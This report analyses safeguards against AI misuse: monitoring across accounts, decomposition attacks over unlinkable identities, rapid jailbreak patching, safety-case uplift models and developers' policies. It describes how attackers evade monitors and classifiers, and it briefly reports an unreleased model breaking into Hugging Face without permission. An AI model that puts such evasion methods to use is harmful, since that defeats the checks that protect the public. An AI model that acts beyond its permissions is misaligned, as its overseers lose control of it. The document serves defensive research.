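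Comparing a new exchange with a summary of each group takes much less computation than comparing it with every past exchange, and the final step rarely runs, so the monitor adds almost no delay for about 99% of traffic. In simulations of cyberattacks spread over many accounts, it detected the misuse about 30% earlier than a standard monitor. To the researchers' surprise, it also detected ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers tended to reuse variants of the same jailbreak on different accounts.

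Catching an attack 30% earlier is a real but modest gain. In the most demanding mix the researchers describe, about one conversation in 100 was harmful. A large commercial service probably has a far smaller share, and Brown and colleagues found that the monitor's advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew. One strength of the test, which many others lack, is that people with full knowledge of the monitor spent two months trying to beat it, and the researchers used what they learned to improve it.

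### When the accounts cannot be linked

No monitor can always tell from traffic alone whether several accounts belong to one person. Suppose three accounts each ask one harmless question, and the three answers together complete a harmful task. The accounts may belong to three strangers or to one person. If the company's records are identical in both cases, no rule that relies only on those records can treat the cases differently.

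Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) formalised this in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. Their ideal defender sees every past request and knows exactly which ones the service can link and what each answer provides. They proved that, against an attacker with a fixed plan and no second tries, the outcome depends on the behaviour of harmless users who ask for the same help. If those users return under recognisable accounts, the defender can be strict with newcomers while blocking few harmless users. If they also arrive as newcomers, the defender has to block both them and the attacker, or neither.

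If a defender may block only a small, fixed share of harmless requests, the attacker's chance of success approaches certainty as retries increase. Sun and colleagues tested ten policies on 91 tasks, mixed with 11,393 harmless requests for the same kinds of help. A policy could block at most 1% of those harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. Every policy either exceeded these limits or failed to stop the attacks. An attacker who learned only from which requests got through succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who kept to a fixed plan.

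These results are discouraging for monitoring, but they concern requests that a model should answer when it sees each one alone. Most jailbreak attempts contain something harmful that a classifier might notice. The theorem also assumes that the attacker can open new accounts that the service cannot link to the old ones, and Sun and colleagues note that its conclusion can be avoided if new identities cost something. In the ban model, their pessimism is nearly right if accounts cost 30 cents, but a price of $200 would make long searches too expensive for most people.

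### Repairing a bypass after it works

Monitoring also shows the company which attacks got through. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) argued that developers should get better at fixing failures quickly rather than rely on a defence never failing. They showed the defender one successful example of each of six known kinds of jailbreak. A language model then wrote about 1,000 imitations of each kind, and the researchers retrained a classifier on the imitations and harmless queries.

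The retrained classifier cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold for new attacks of the same kinds and more than 15-fold for modified versions. Most of the benefit came from the imitations. The average success rate across both groups was 12% without them and about 1.3% with them. The classifier refused only slightly more harmless queries than before, but the test probably understated the increase because its harmless queries came from the same collection as those used in training.

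The 15-fold figure is the better guide to practice, because an attacker who finds a method blocked will modify it. If *p* falls by a factor of 15, an automated search needs 15 times as many attempts, which may still be cheap. Patches and bans are much more effective together than separately, because with bans in place the attacker also needs 15 times as many accounts. In the earlier example, the number of accounts rises from 3,470 to about 52,000, and their total cost, at $20 each, rises from $69,000 to about $1 million.

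*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has been updating a commercial classifier used on live traffic at the Chinese security company Sangfor since April 2026. Once staff confirm a new kind of failure, the system writes about 4,000 training examples, checks them, retrains the classifier and tests the result. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. The old manual process took 40 to 90 hours. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without people having to take over.

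The 16 to 24 hours seem to start when staff confirm the problem, so they exclude the time it takes to notice it. For a new jailbreak technique, staff first collect at least 30 examples. When the system searches traffic on its own for new kinds of harmful content, it alerts staff only after finding a cluster of at least 30 conversations. An attacker who needs five answers could finish long before then. Other systems learn from published material instead. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) searches for new jailbreak datasets and research papers at an interval the operator chooses, such as a week or a month. This doesn't help against a method its inventor keeps private.

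The public has almost no information about how fast the leading AI companies respond, AI Frontiers found, and the known cases vary widely. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that OpenAI fixed two flaws in its ChatGPT Agent within one business day of learning about them from CAISI. Those flaws combined ordinary software weaknesses with the hijacking of an AI agent, and may have been easier to fix than a jailbreak. Anthropic had its new classifier for Fable 5 in place 18 days after the shutdown. Barton-Cooper, a coauthor of the AI Frontiers article, emailed SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that had produced guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

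Outside reports matter because a company's own monitoring will miss some bypasses. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI have backed bug bounties for this reason, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. AI Frontiers warns that some people who find a jailbreak may sell it to criminals if they can't get paid for reporting it.

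Fixing a jailbreak quickly helps more when the attacker needs many answers. Suppose a universal jailbreak costs $10,000 to find and yields 50 useful answers a day. Each answer costs $2 if the jailbreak lasts 100 days, but $200 if the company closes it after one day. An attacker who wants a single answer pays $10,000 either way. Peng and colleagues likewise consider their own proposal inadequate by itself where one harmful answer could directly cause great damage. They expect it to work better when misuse requires long contact with the model, or when people test a jailbreak on something trivial before using it for something dangerous.

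### Attacks that the company never sees

Accounts, flags and patches all require the model to run on the company's computers. If a developer publishes a model's weights, or a thief steals them, anyone with a copy can make attempts that nobody else sees. In the ban model, *d* is then zero, so the attacker eventually succeeds for any *p* above zero. The attacker can also retrain the model until it stops refusing, and patching the original does not change the copies. Distillation can have a similar result, because the new model may learn some of the original's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba's campaign.

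An attacker can also search for a jailbreak elsewhere. One developed on an open model, or bought from whoever found it, may work on the first few attempts against a hosted model. Suppose it raises *p* to 20% while *d* stays at 50%. A single account then gives the attacker a 29% chance of success under a one-strike rule and an 81% chance under a five-strike rule. Bans add little because the attacker has already done the searching elsewhere. A defence that monitors queries cannot detect an attack prepared without sending any, a gap that Chen, Carlini and Wagner acknowledged in 2019.

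Strong safeguards may also lead people to use models with weaker ones. After Claude refused some of its requests, the platform for virologists began sending sensitive questions to a competitor's model. Employees at the Chinese developer Zhipu gave up trying to extract Fable 5's cyber abilities and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they judged the safeguards on those models to be weaker. A bird flu researcher used only Anthropic's weakest models for weeks because classifiers blocked the work on stronger ones. Anthropic estimates that this researcher got much less help as a result, so the safeguards did some good even though the work continued. In general, safeguards do more good when the best poorly protected model is less capable.

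All these cases come from a company describing the misuse it detected. Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos models in the period apart from one case of distillation. Strong safeguards may have pushed attackers elsewhere, but a few skilled attackers may also have gone unnoticed. Some traffic is harder to examine because certain customers have agreements under which nobody retains the content of their exchanges. The virologists' platform kept reaching Claude through such customers after the bans. Traffic is also harder to examine when criminals use access keys stolen from legitimate businesses, because the accounts have real owners and ordinary histories. One attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks.

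Finally, some harm happens too fast for anyone to respond. Scientists used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. Their account served more than a dozen customers of a reseller. Anthropic doesn't accuse the scientists of bad intentions, but a malicious user could have worked just as quickly. In another case, criminals using Claude went from one stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Even a 16-hour classifier update would have come too late for that company.

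## How reliable safeguards must be for a safety case

Bans, monitoring and fast repairs all make an attack slower or more expensive, but a developer still has to decide whether its safeguards are good enough to release a model. It cannot decide this from a single figure such as 99.9%. If the safeguards stop 99.9% of attempts, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts will probably get through. If they stop 99.9% of attackers, and 10,000 people attack in a year, ten will succeed. Ten successes might be tolerable if the model taught people to pick locks, but not if it helped them start an epidemic.

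A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. The developer first chooses that level, then works out how well the safeguards must perform to keep the risk below it.

### Targets for aircraft and reactors

Engineers in other industries already work backwards like this. Aviation authorities want each kind of failure that could destroy a large passenger aircraft to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. When they set this target, serious accidents were happening about once in a million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. The authorities wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one such accident in ten million hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and allowed each a hundredth of that rate. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission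 has a similar benchmark of one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation, or about one a century for 100 reactors.

These targets concern random faults. A valve that fails once in 10,000 uses this year will probably fail about as often next year, and its failures aren't timed to do the most damage. Suppose a model's safeguards fail on exactly one input in a billion. If users sent inputs at random, failures would be rare. But an attacker who finds the one bad input can send it every day, and can publish it for others to use.

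Aviation and nuclear power both treat deliberate attacks as a separate problem. Aviation's billion-hour target leaves out sabotage. American nuclear plants must protect against a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers a plant must be able to defeat, including their weapons and any help from insiders. This is a better precedent for AI safeguards than the billion-hour target because it specifies who is attacking and with what resources.

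In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which concerns the risks of training models rather than misuse, OpenAI treats safety cases as something to work towards. The company concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

### Measuring how long evasion takes

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) work through the argument for a hypothetical developer. Three of the six authors were at AISI, and the method follows the institute's *Principles for Safeguard Evaluation*. Under these, a developer first states which attackers and harm the safeguards must cover, then describes the safeguards, tests them and writes up the argument.

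The attackers in the example are novices, people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. Each works for more than two weeks on a project to cause large-scale harm, such as making a weapon. Clymer and colleagues call each project a "misuse attempt", but one project can involve thousands of attempts if an attempt means a single input to a model.

The developer asks experts to write a set of harmful requests that represents what such a project would need. It then pays a red team to get the model to answer them. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model would be without safeguards). For each red-teamer, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the hours spent getting past the safeguards. This effort curve is more informative than a success rate because it shows how much time an attacker must spend to get each further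 answer.

Bans would interrupt this test, so the developer measures the delay they cause separately. Red-teamers in the main test keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds the time they would have needed to get a new account. A second red team measures how long that takes, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that the team can't try. If a red-teamer works for 30 hours and would have been banned four times, with each ban adding five hours, the curve shows 50 hours.

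The result is only as good as the red team, so Clymer and colleagues discuss its incentives at length. The developer hires people with a record of beating safeguards, pays them bonuses for success and drops those who do much worse than their peers. It does not give them company shares, since shareholders might prefer the model to pass. Red-teamers may use anything a novice could use, including jailbreaks for sale on black markets. They may also start with the easiest requests, although a real project would need particular answers in a particular order.

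Deciding how much the red team should know about the right answers is harder. The most realistic test would penalise wrong submissions, because a novice who follows wrong instructions loses time. The most cautious test would tell red-teamers the right answers in advance. In Clymer and colleagues' compromise, red-teamers don't know the answers but can submit up to once every five minutes and see their score. This gives them feedback that a novice in a laboratory wouldn't have, so it probably makes the safeguards look weaker than they are.

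### From hours to expected harm

An effort curve does not show whether the effort is enough to put attackers off. For that, Clymer and colleagues build an uplift model, which estimates how much harm the AI system adds. It needs the following quantities:

- *a* is the expected number of projects per year.
- *D* is the expected damage from each success.
- *f*(*t*) is the distribution of attackers' persistence, meaning how long they work before they stop.
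- *s*₀(*t*), *s*₁(*t*) and *s*₂(*t*) are the chances that a project of length *t* succeeds with no AI assistant, with an unprotected one and with a protected one.
- *Q* is the number of requests a novice makes per day with an unprotected assistant.
- *E*(*r*) is the total time needed to get past the safeguards for *r* requests, taken from the effort curves.

The chance of success rises with the time spent, so each *s* is a time-cost curve. The yearly risk with no assistant is the number of projects, times the damage per success, times the average chance of success over all levels of persistence:

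*R*₀ = *aD* ∫ *s*₀(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

The risk with a protected assistant has the same form:

*R*₂ = *aD* ∫ *s*₂(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

The uplift is *U* = *R*₂ − *R*₀. The published equation for *R*₀ contains the curve for the unprotected assistant. This must be a misprint, because it would make the uplift zero for a model without safeguards and negative for a model with them.

The remaining step is to find *s*₂, which nobody can measure directly. Clymer and colleagues assume that safeguards only slow novices down:

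*s*₂(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *s*₁(*r*/*Q*).

A novice who has made *r* requests has the same chance of success either way, but takes *E*(*r*) longer to get there with safeguards than without them.

Suppose a project needs 180 answers and a novice can use three a day. With an unprotected model, that takes 60 days. If each answer needs its own jailbreak, at five hours each, the novice spends another 900 hours, or about 112 working days. If a universal jailbreak takes 40 hours to find and then works every time, the delay is only five days. Suppose also that people who stop before getting all 180 answers never succeed, and the chance of giving up is the same every day. The table shows how many people would still succeed, as a share of those who would succeed with an unprotected model.

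| Average persistence | Separate jailbreaks (112 extra days) | One universal jailbreak (5 extra days) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 2% | 85% |
| 90 days | 29% | 95% |

The same safeguards prevent 98% of the successes by impatient attackers and 71% of those by more patient ones. They do little against a universal jailbreak, however patient the attacker is. A developer could therefore run a perfect red-team exercise and still badly misjudge the risk because it was wrong about how long attackers persist.

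Taken literally, the equation for *s*₂ also implies that strong enough safeguards make the uplift negative, because a novice who keeps trying to get past them has a lower chance of success than one with no assistant. Some novices may waste their time this way, but a sensible one would give up on the model and use a library. A cautious developer should therefore not let the estimate of *s*₂ fall below *s*₀.

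### What the model assumes

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions. They admit that some are false but argue that a developer can choose inputs so that every error overstates the risk.

1. A novice needs at least two weeks to succeed.
2. The number of projects per year is fixed, and they start at an even rate.
3. Projects are independent of one another.
4. The assistant affects the risk only by changing how much time a project takes.
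5. Novices make the same requests in the same order as they would to an unprotected model.
6. Novices make a fixed number of requests per day and gain nothing from making more.

The second assumption is doubtful because a capable assistant may attract people who would never have tried without one. The third, that projects are independent, does not affect the expected number of successes, provided each project's chance of success is unchanged. But a jailbreak posted online raises all those chances at once, so a bad year would have many more successes than the average year.

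Novices may be more resourceful than the fifth assumption implies. A novice whose request is blocked could change the plan so that the request isn't needed, ask another company's model or look the answer up. If the blocked requests are the easiest to replace, the extra time on the effort curve overstates the protection.

The attackers' budget is another weak point. A novice with $30,000 could afford the roughly seven hours of expert work that AISI needed to break one well-defended model in 2025, if anyone with the skill were willing to sell. The hypothetical developer therefore offers bounties for jailbreaks and buys them on black markets whenever a novice could afford them. The developer can then fix the vulnerability, but the seller can still sell the jailbreak to someone else first.

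### A toy calculation

The following numbers are invented to show how the required reliability changes. Suppose 1,000 people a year start a project to make a weapon, each success kills 1,000 people, and 0.01% of projects succeed without AI. That is an average of one success every ten years, or 100 deaths a year. If an unprotected model raises the chance of success to 0.1%, it adds an average of 900 deaths a year, for a total of 1,000.

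Suppose society, or the developer, sets a limit of 90 added deaths a year. The safeguards can then leave at most a tenth of the model's increase in a project's chance of success, which makes that chance 0.019%. If each success would kill a million people, the unprotected model would add 900,000 deaths a year, and the same limit would allow the safeguards to leave only one ten-thousandth of the increase.

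| Projects per year | Deaths per success | Success with an unprotected model | Added deaths per year without safeguards | Share of the added success that safeguards may leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 900 | 1 in 10 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 9,900 | 1 in 110 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 900,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 9 | all of it |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 9,000 | 1 in 100 |

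The same limit of 90 deaths therefore requires anything from no safeguards to safeguards that remove 99.99% of the added success. Protection outside the model can also reduce how reliable the safeguards must be. In the first row, if better medicine cut the deaths per success from 1,000 to 100, the model without safeguards would add 90 deaths and just meet the limit. Clymer and colleagues leave such measures out of their safety case but note that the uplift model could include them.

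These shares differ from block rates. A classifier that blocks 90% of attempts doesn't remove 90% of the added success, because an attacker who can retry freely needs only ten attempts per answer on average. In the earlier example, where people persist for 30 days on average, the safeguards would have to add about 69 days to a project to remove 90% of the added success, and about 276 days to leave one ten-thousandth of it.

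That second figure is only four times the first because the example assumes that the number of people still working falls exponentially. If a few attackers are far more stubborn, high reliability takes much longer to achieve. Suppose that, from day 60 onwards, the number still working is inversely proportional to the square of the elapsed time. Removing 90% of the added success then takes about 130 extra days, but reducing it to one ten-thousandth takes about 16 years. Nobody has good data on the most stubborn attackers, although the safety case for the worst harms depends almost entirely on them.

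A developer can't check the result by direct trial either. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that fewer than one protected project in 10,000 succeeds would take about 30,000 complete projects without a success. The red team measures hours instead, and the uplift model converts them into a probability of success.

### How fast the developer must respond

Since a determined search may eventually beat any safeguard, the safety case also relies on the developer continuing to find and fix weaknesses after release. The hypothetical developer tests its safeguards before release and keeps red-teaming them afterwards. When the estimated risk approaches the limit, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access to the model.

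Clymer and colleagues simulated the worst case to find out whether correcting a failure within a month is quick enough. Novices start projects at random times, and at some point a universal jailbreak makes every safeguard useless. Novices who are partway through keep their progress and continue at the speed an unprotected model allows. The risk rises gradually because a project takes time even with full help. In the example, the risk took three months to exceed the limit, so a correction within one month would have prevented that.

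(The published pseudo-code for the simulation seems to count the progress made before the jailbreak twice. If the researchers ran it as printed, it would have overstated the risk, so the true delay would be somewhat longer.)

The three-month figure comes from illustrative settings rather than evidence about real attackers, and the researchers call the one-month correction period arbitrary. That month starts when the developer notices the problem. If the risk crosses the limit after 91 days and the correction takes 30, the developer has 61 days to discover the jailbreak. A public jailbreak would probably come to light much sooner, but a private one might not.

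The simulation also assumes that a new jailbreak doesn't change how many projects people start. A widely reported jailbreak might well bring in new attackers, which would make the risk rise faster.

The argument here depends even more on the assumption that novices gain nothing from extra requests. In the paper's example of the evidence for a safety case, experts judge three answers a day to be the most a novice can use. At that rate, an attacker collects 90 answers in a month, half the 180 in the earlier example. If the attacker could instead ask all the questions in one afternoon, a repair the next day would come too late. So the developer needs good evidence that new questions keep arising as the attacker's work goes on.

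The argument fails for harms that need few requests or little time. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge this and leave fast attacks as an open problem. A month, or even a day, is far too long when a cyberattack takes an afternoon. In such cases, the developer has to prevent the first success, keep the dangerous ability away from the public, or reduce the damage a success can do.

OpenAI has taken the second course with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it has placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. At this level, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI announced that at first only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work. In the uplift model, this reduces the number of projects that can use the ability.

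Faster monitoring is possible, but it requires more computing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring examines every token, aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and uses roughly 20% more computing. OpenAI introduced it after an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so it is meant mainly to catch models acting without permission rather than users misusing them. An alert within 30 minutes still leaves time for the quickest attacks, and someone has to act on it.

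### The objection that the inputs are guesses

Nobody knows how many people a year would try to make a weapon with an AI model, how long they would persist or how many they would kill. If the number of projects, the deaths per success and the added chance of success in the first row of the toy table are each three times too low, the true toll without safeguards is 24,300 added deaths a year, and safeguards can leave at most 1/270 of the added chance of success instead of 1/10. If all three are three times too high, the toll is 33 and the model needs no safeguards.

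Clymer and colleagues don't dispute this. They call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and advise caution wherever the conclusion depends on its details. They argue that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. A developer who releases an AI system without such a model has still made a judgement about how many attackers there are and how much harm they could do, but nobody else can see or challenge it.

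A developer can err on the safe side, but this also has drawbacks. If it multiplies five inputs and overstates each threefold, the estimated risk is 243 times too high. Clymer and colleagues worry that such estimates would "cry wolf" and burden companies for no reason. Companies may also start to ignore alarms they consider absurd.

The model is much easier to defend for some uses than for others. It multiplies every risk by the number of projects and the damage per success, so these two inputs cancel out when a developer calculates what fraction of the uplift a safeguard removes. That fraction depends only on the time-cost curves and attackers' persistence. A developer can therefore compare two safeguards, or decide whether faster repairs would help more than stricter bans, without knowing how many attackers exist. But the developer needs every input to show that the total risk is below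 a limit.

The rest of the safety case has to show that the model can add serious risk only by helping novices along one particular route, and that the requests given to the red team represent that route. The main evidence for both claims is expert opinion. The claims are easier to defend for a narrow danger, such as one type of biological weapon, than for cyberattacks, which take many forms. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing tasks that are especially easy or look especially harmless, because a model that resists those will probably resist the others too.

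The developer also chooses the experts and profits from the release. The figure would be much more credible if an outside reviewer could change the inputs and see whether the conclusion still holds.

### What developers promise

The leading companies have adopted parts of this approach but not its numbers. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic recommends that every developer of such a model make "a strong argument" that using it will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument should include a strong case that attackers can't easily jailbreak the model in a reliable and lasting way.

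This is close to a limit on uplift, but Anthropic doesn't say how large an increase in likelihood counts as "significantly". In the toy calculation, if each success kills 1,000 people, a limit of 90 deaths lets a project's chance of success nearly double, from 0.01% to 0.019%. If each success kills a million, the same limit lets the chance rise by less than a thousandth of its original value, and a developer could call either increase insignificant.

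Anthropic sets a higher standard for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind. Even a well-funded team should be unlikely to jailbreak such a model reliably. This standard is much harder to meet than the one in the example safety case, which covers only novices.

For its own models, Anthropic promises classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", along with red-teaming, bug bounties and controls on who gets exemptions. Outsiders could check part of this in principle by running the same attacks on the old and new systems. But the promised minimum is based on earlier safeguards rather than a tolerable amount of harm. A model ten times as dangerous as its predecessor needs better classifiers. Anthropic expects to keep meeting the standard it recommends but won't guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting.

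Anthropic used to be more specific about the measures themselves. Its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) describes a plan from October 2024 to protect more dangerous models with four layers: access controls, classifiers that act during the exchange, slower monitoring afterwards, and rapid repair of jailbreaks. The company called these plans non-binding. It has since found lists of required controls too rigid for future models and prefers to specify what a developer has to argue. This makes sense when attackers change their methods, since a company could install every item on a list and still have models that are easy to jailbreak. But it also makes a developer's failure harder to prove, because people can disagree about whether an argument is strong. Anthropic recognises this problem and would like independent bodies to judge the arguments.

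For now, Anthropic mostly judges its own risk assessments. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the assessment is adequate. The policy requires an outside review only in some cases, such as when a report on a model that could automate AI research leaves out important information. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, welcomes the greater openness but notes that it still relies largely on the company's own reporting. The reports are also too infrequent to serve as the alarm in the example safety case, where the risk crosses the limit after three months. The alarm would have to come from Anthropic's continuing red-teaming and threat intelligence.

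Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model that reaches the High level of capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the Critical level, the same requirement also applies during development. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal group reviews a report on the safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. The leaders can reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

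On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards met this test, citing the model's improved refusals, its monitoring and a team that responds to new jailbreaks around the clock. It released the model two days later. The measured refusal rate in its cyber jailbreak tests was 91.5%, but OpenAI didn't explain why that rate was sufficient or whether 85% would have failed, which the test leaves to judgement. OpenAI seems dissatisfied with the framework, and announced in August that it was rewriting it. Constantin reports that most of the text dates from 2023 and that the company thinks it no longer fits the systems it is building.

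OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, comes closer to giving a number. It counts an incident as severe if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI promises to release a model only if the remaining risk is at "acceptable levels", and to record why it thinks so and what could make that reasoning fail. This written justification resembles a safety case. But the framework doesn't state what probability of severe harm the company would accept, and a one-in-ten chance per year of 50 deaths is very different from a one-in-a-million chance.

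The clearest pass mark comes from outside the companies, in the Minimal Standard behind FAR.AI's leaderboard. Under this standard, widely available jailbreaks and simple combinations of them should not reliably work on a model. Timm and colleagues argue that a minimum is easy to define because any developer can copy defences that its competitors already use, whereas a full safety case needs much deeper modelling of risk.

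| Standard | What the developer has to show | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Example safety case by Clymer and colleagues | The expected added harm is below a limit | The developer chooses the limit and has one month to correct problems |
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Users are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | None for the remaining risk |
| OpenAI's preparedness framework | Safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk | None for the remaining risk |
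| OpenAI's governance framework | The remaining risk is acceptable | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion counts as severe, with no probability |
| FAR.AI's minimum, by Timm and colleagues | Widely available jailbreaks do not work reliably | Over 75% success in a domain counts as universal |

FAR.AI's standard is easy to test because it doesn't measure harm. A model can fail it and still pose little danger if it can't provide useful information. For the two models that resisted all its attacks, FAR.AI's minimum search cost is $14,200, about half of what the best-funded novices in the example safety case could spend. Those novices may therefore be able to afford to break even a model that passes, and testing the model can't show whether they would persist long enough to spend the money.
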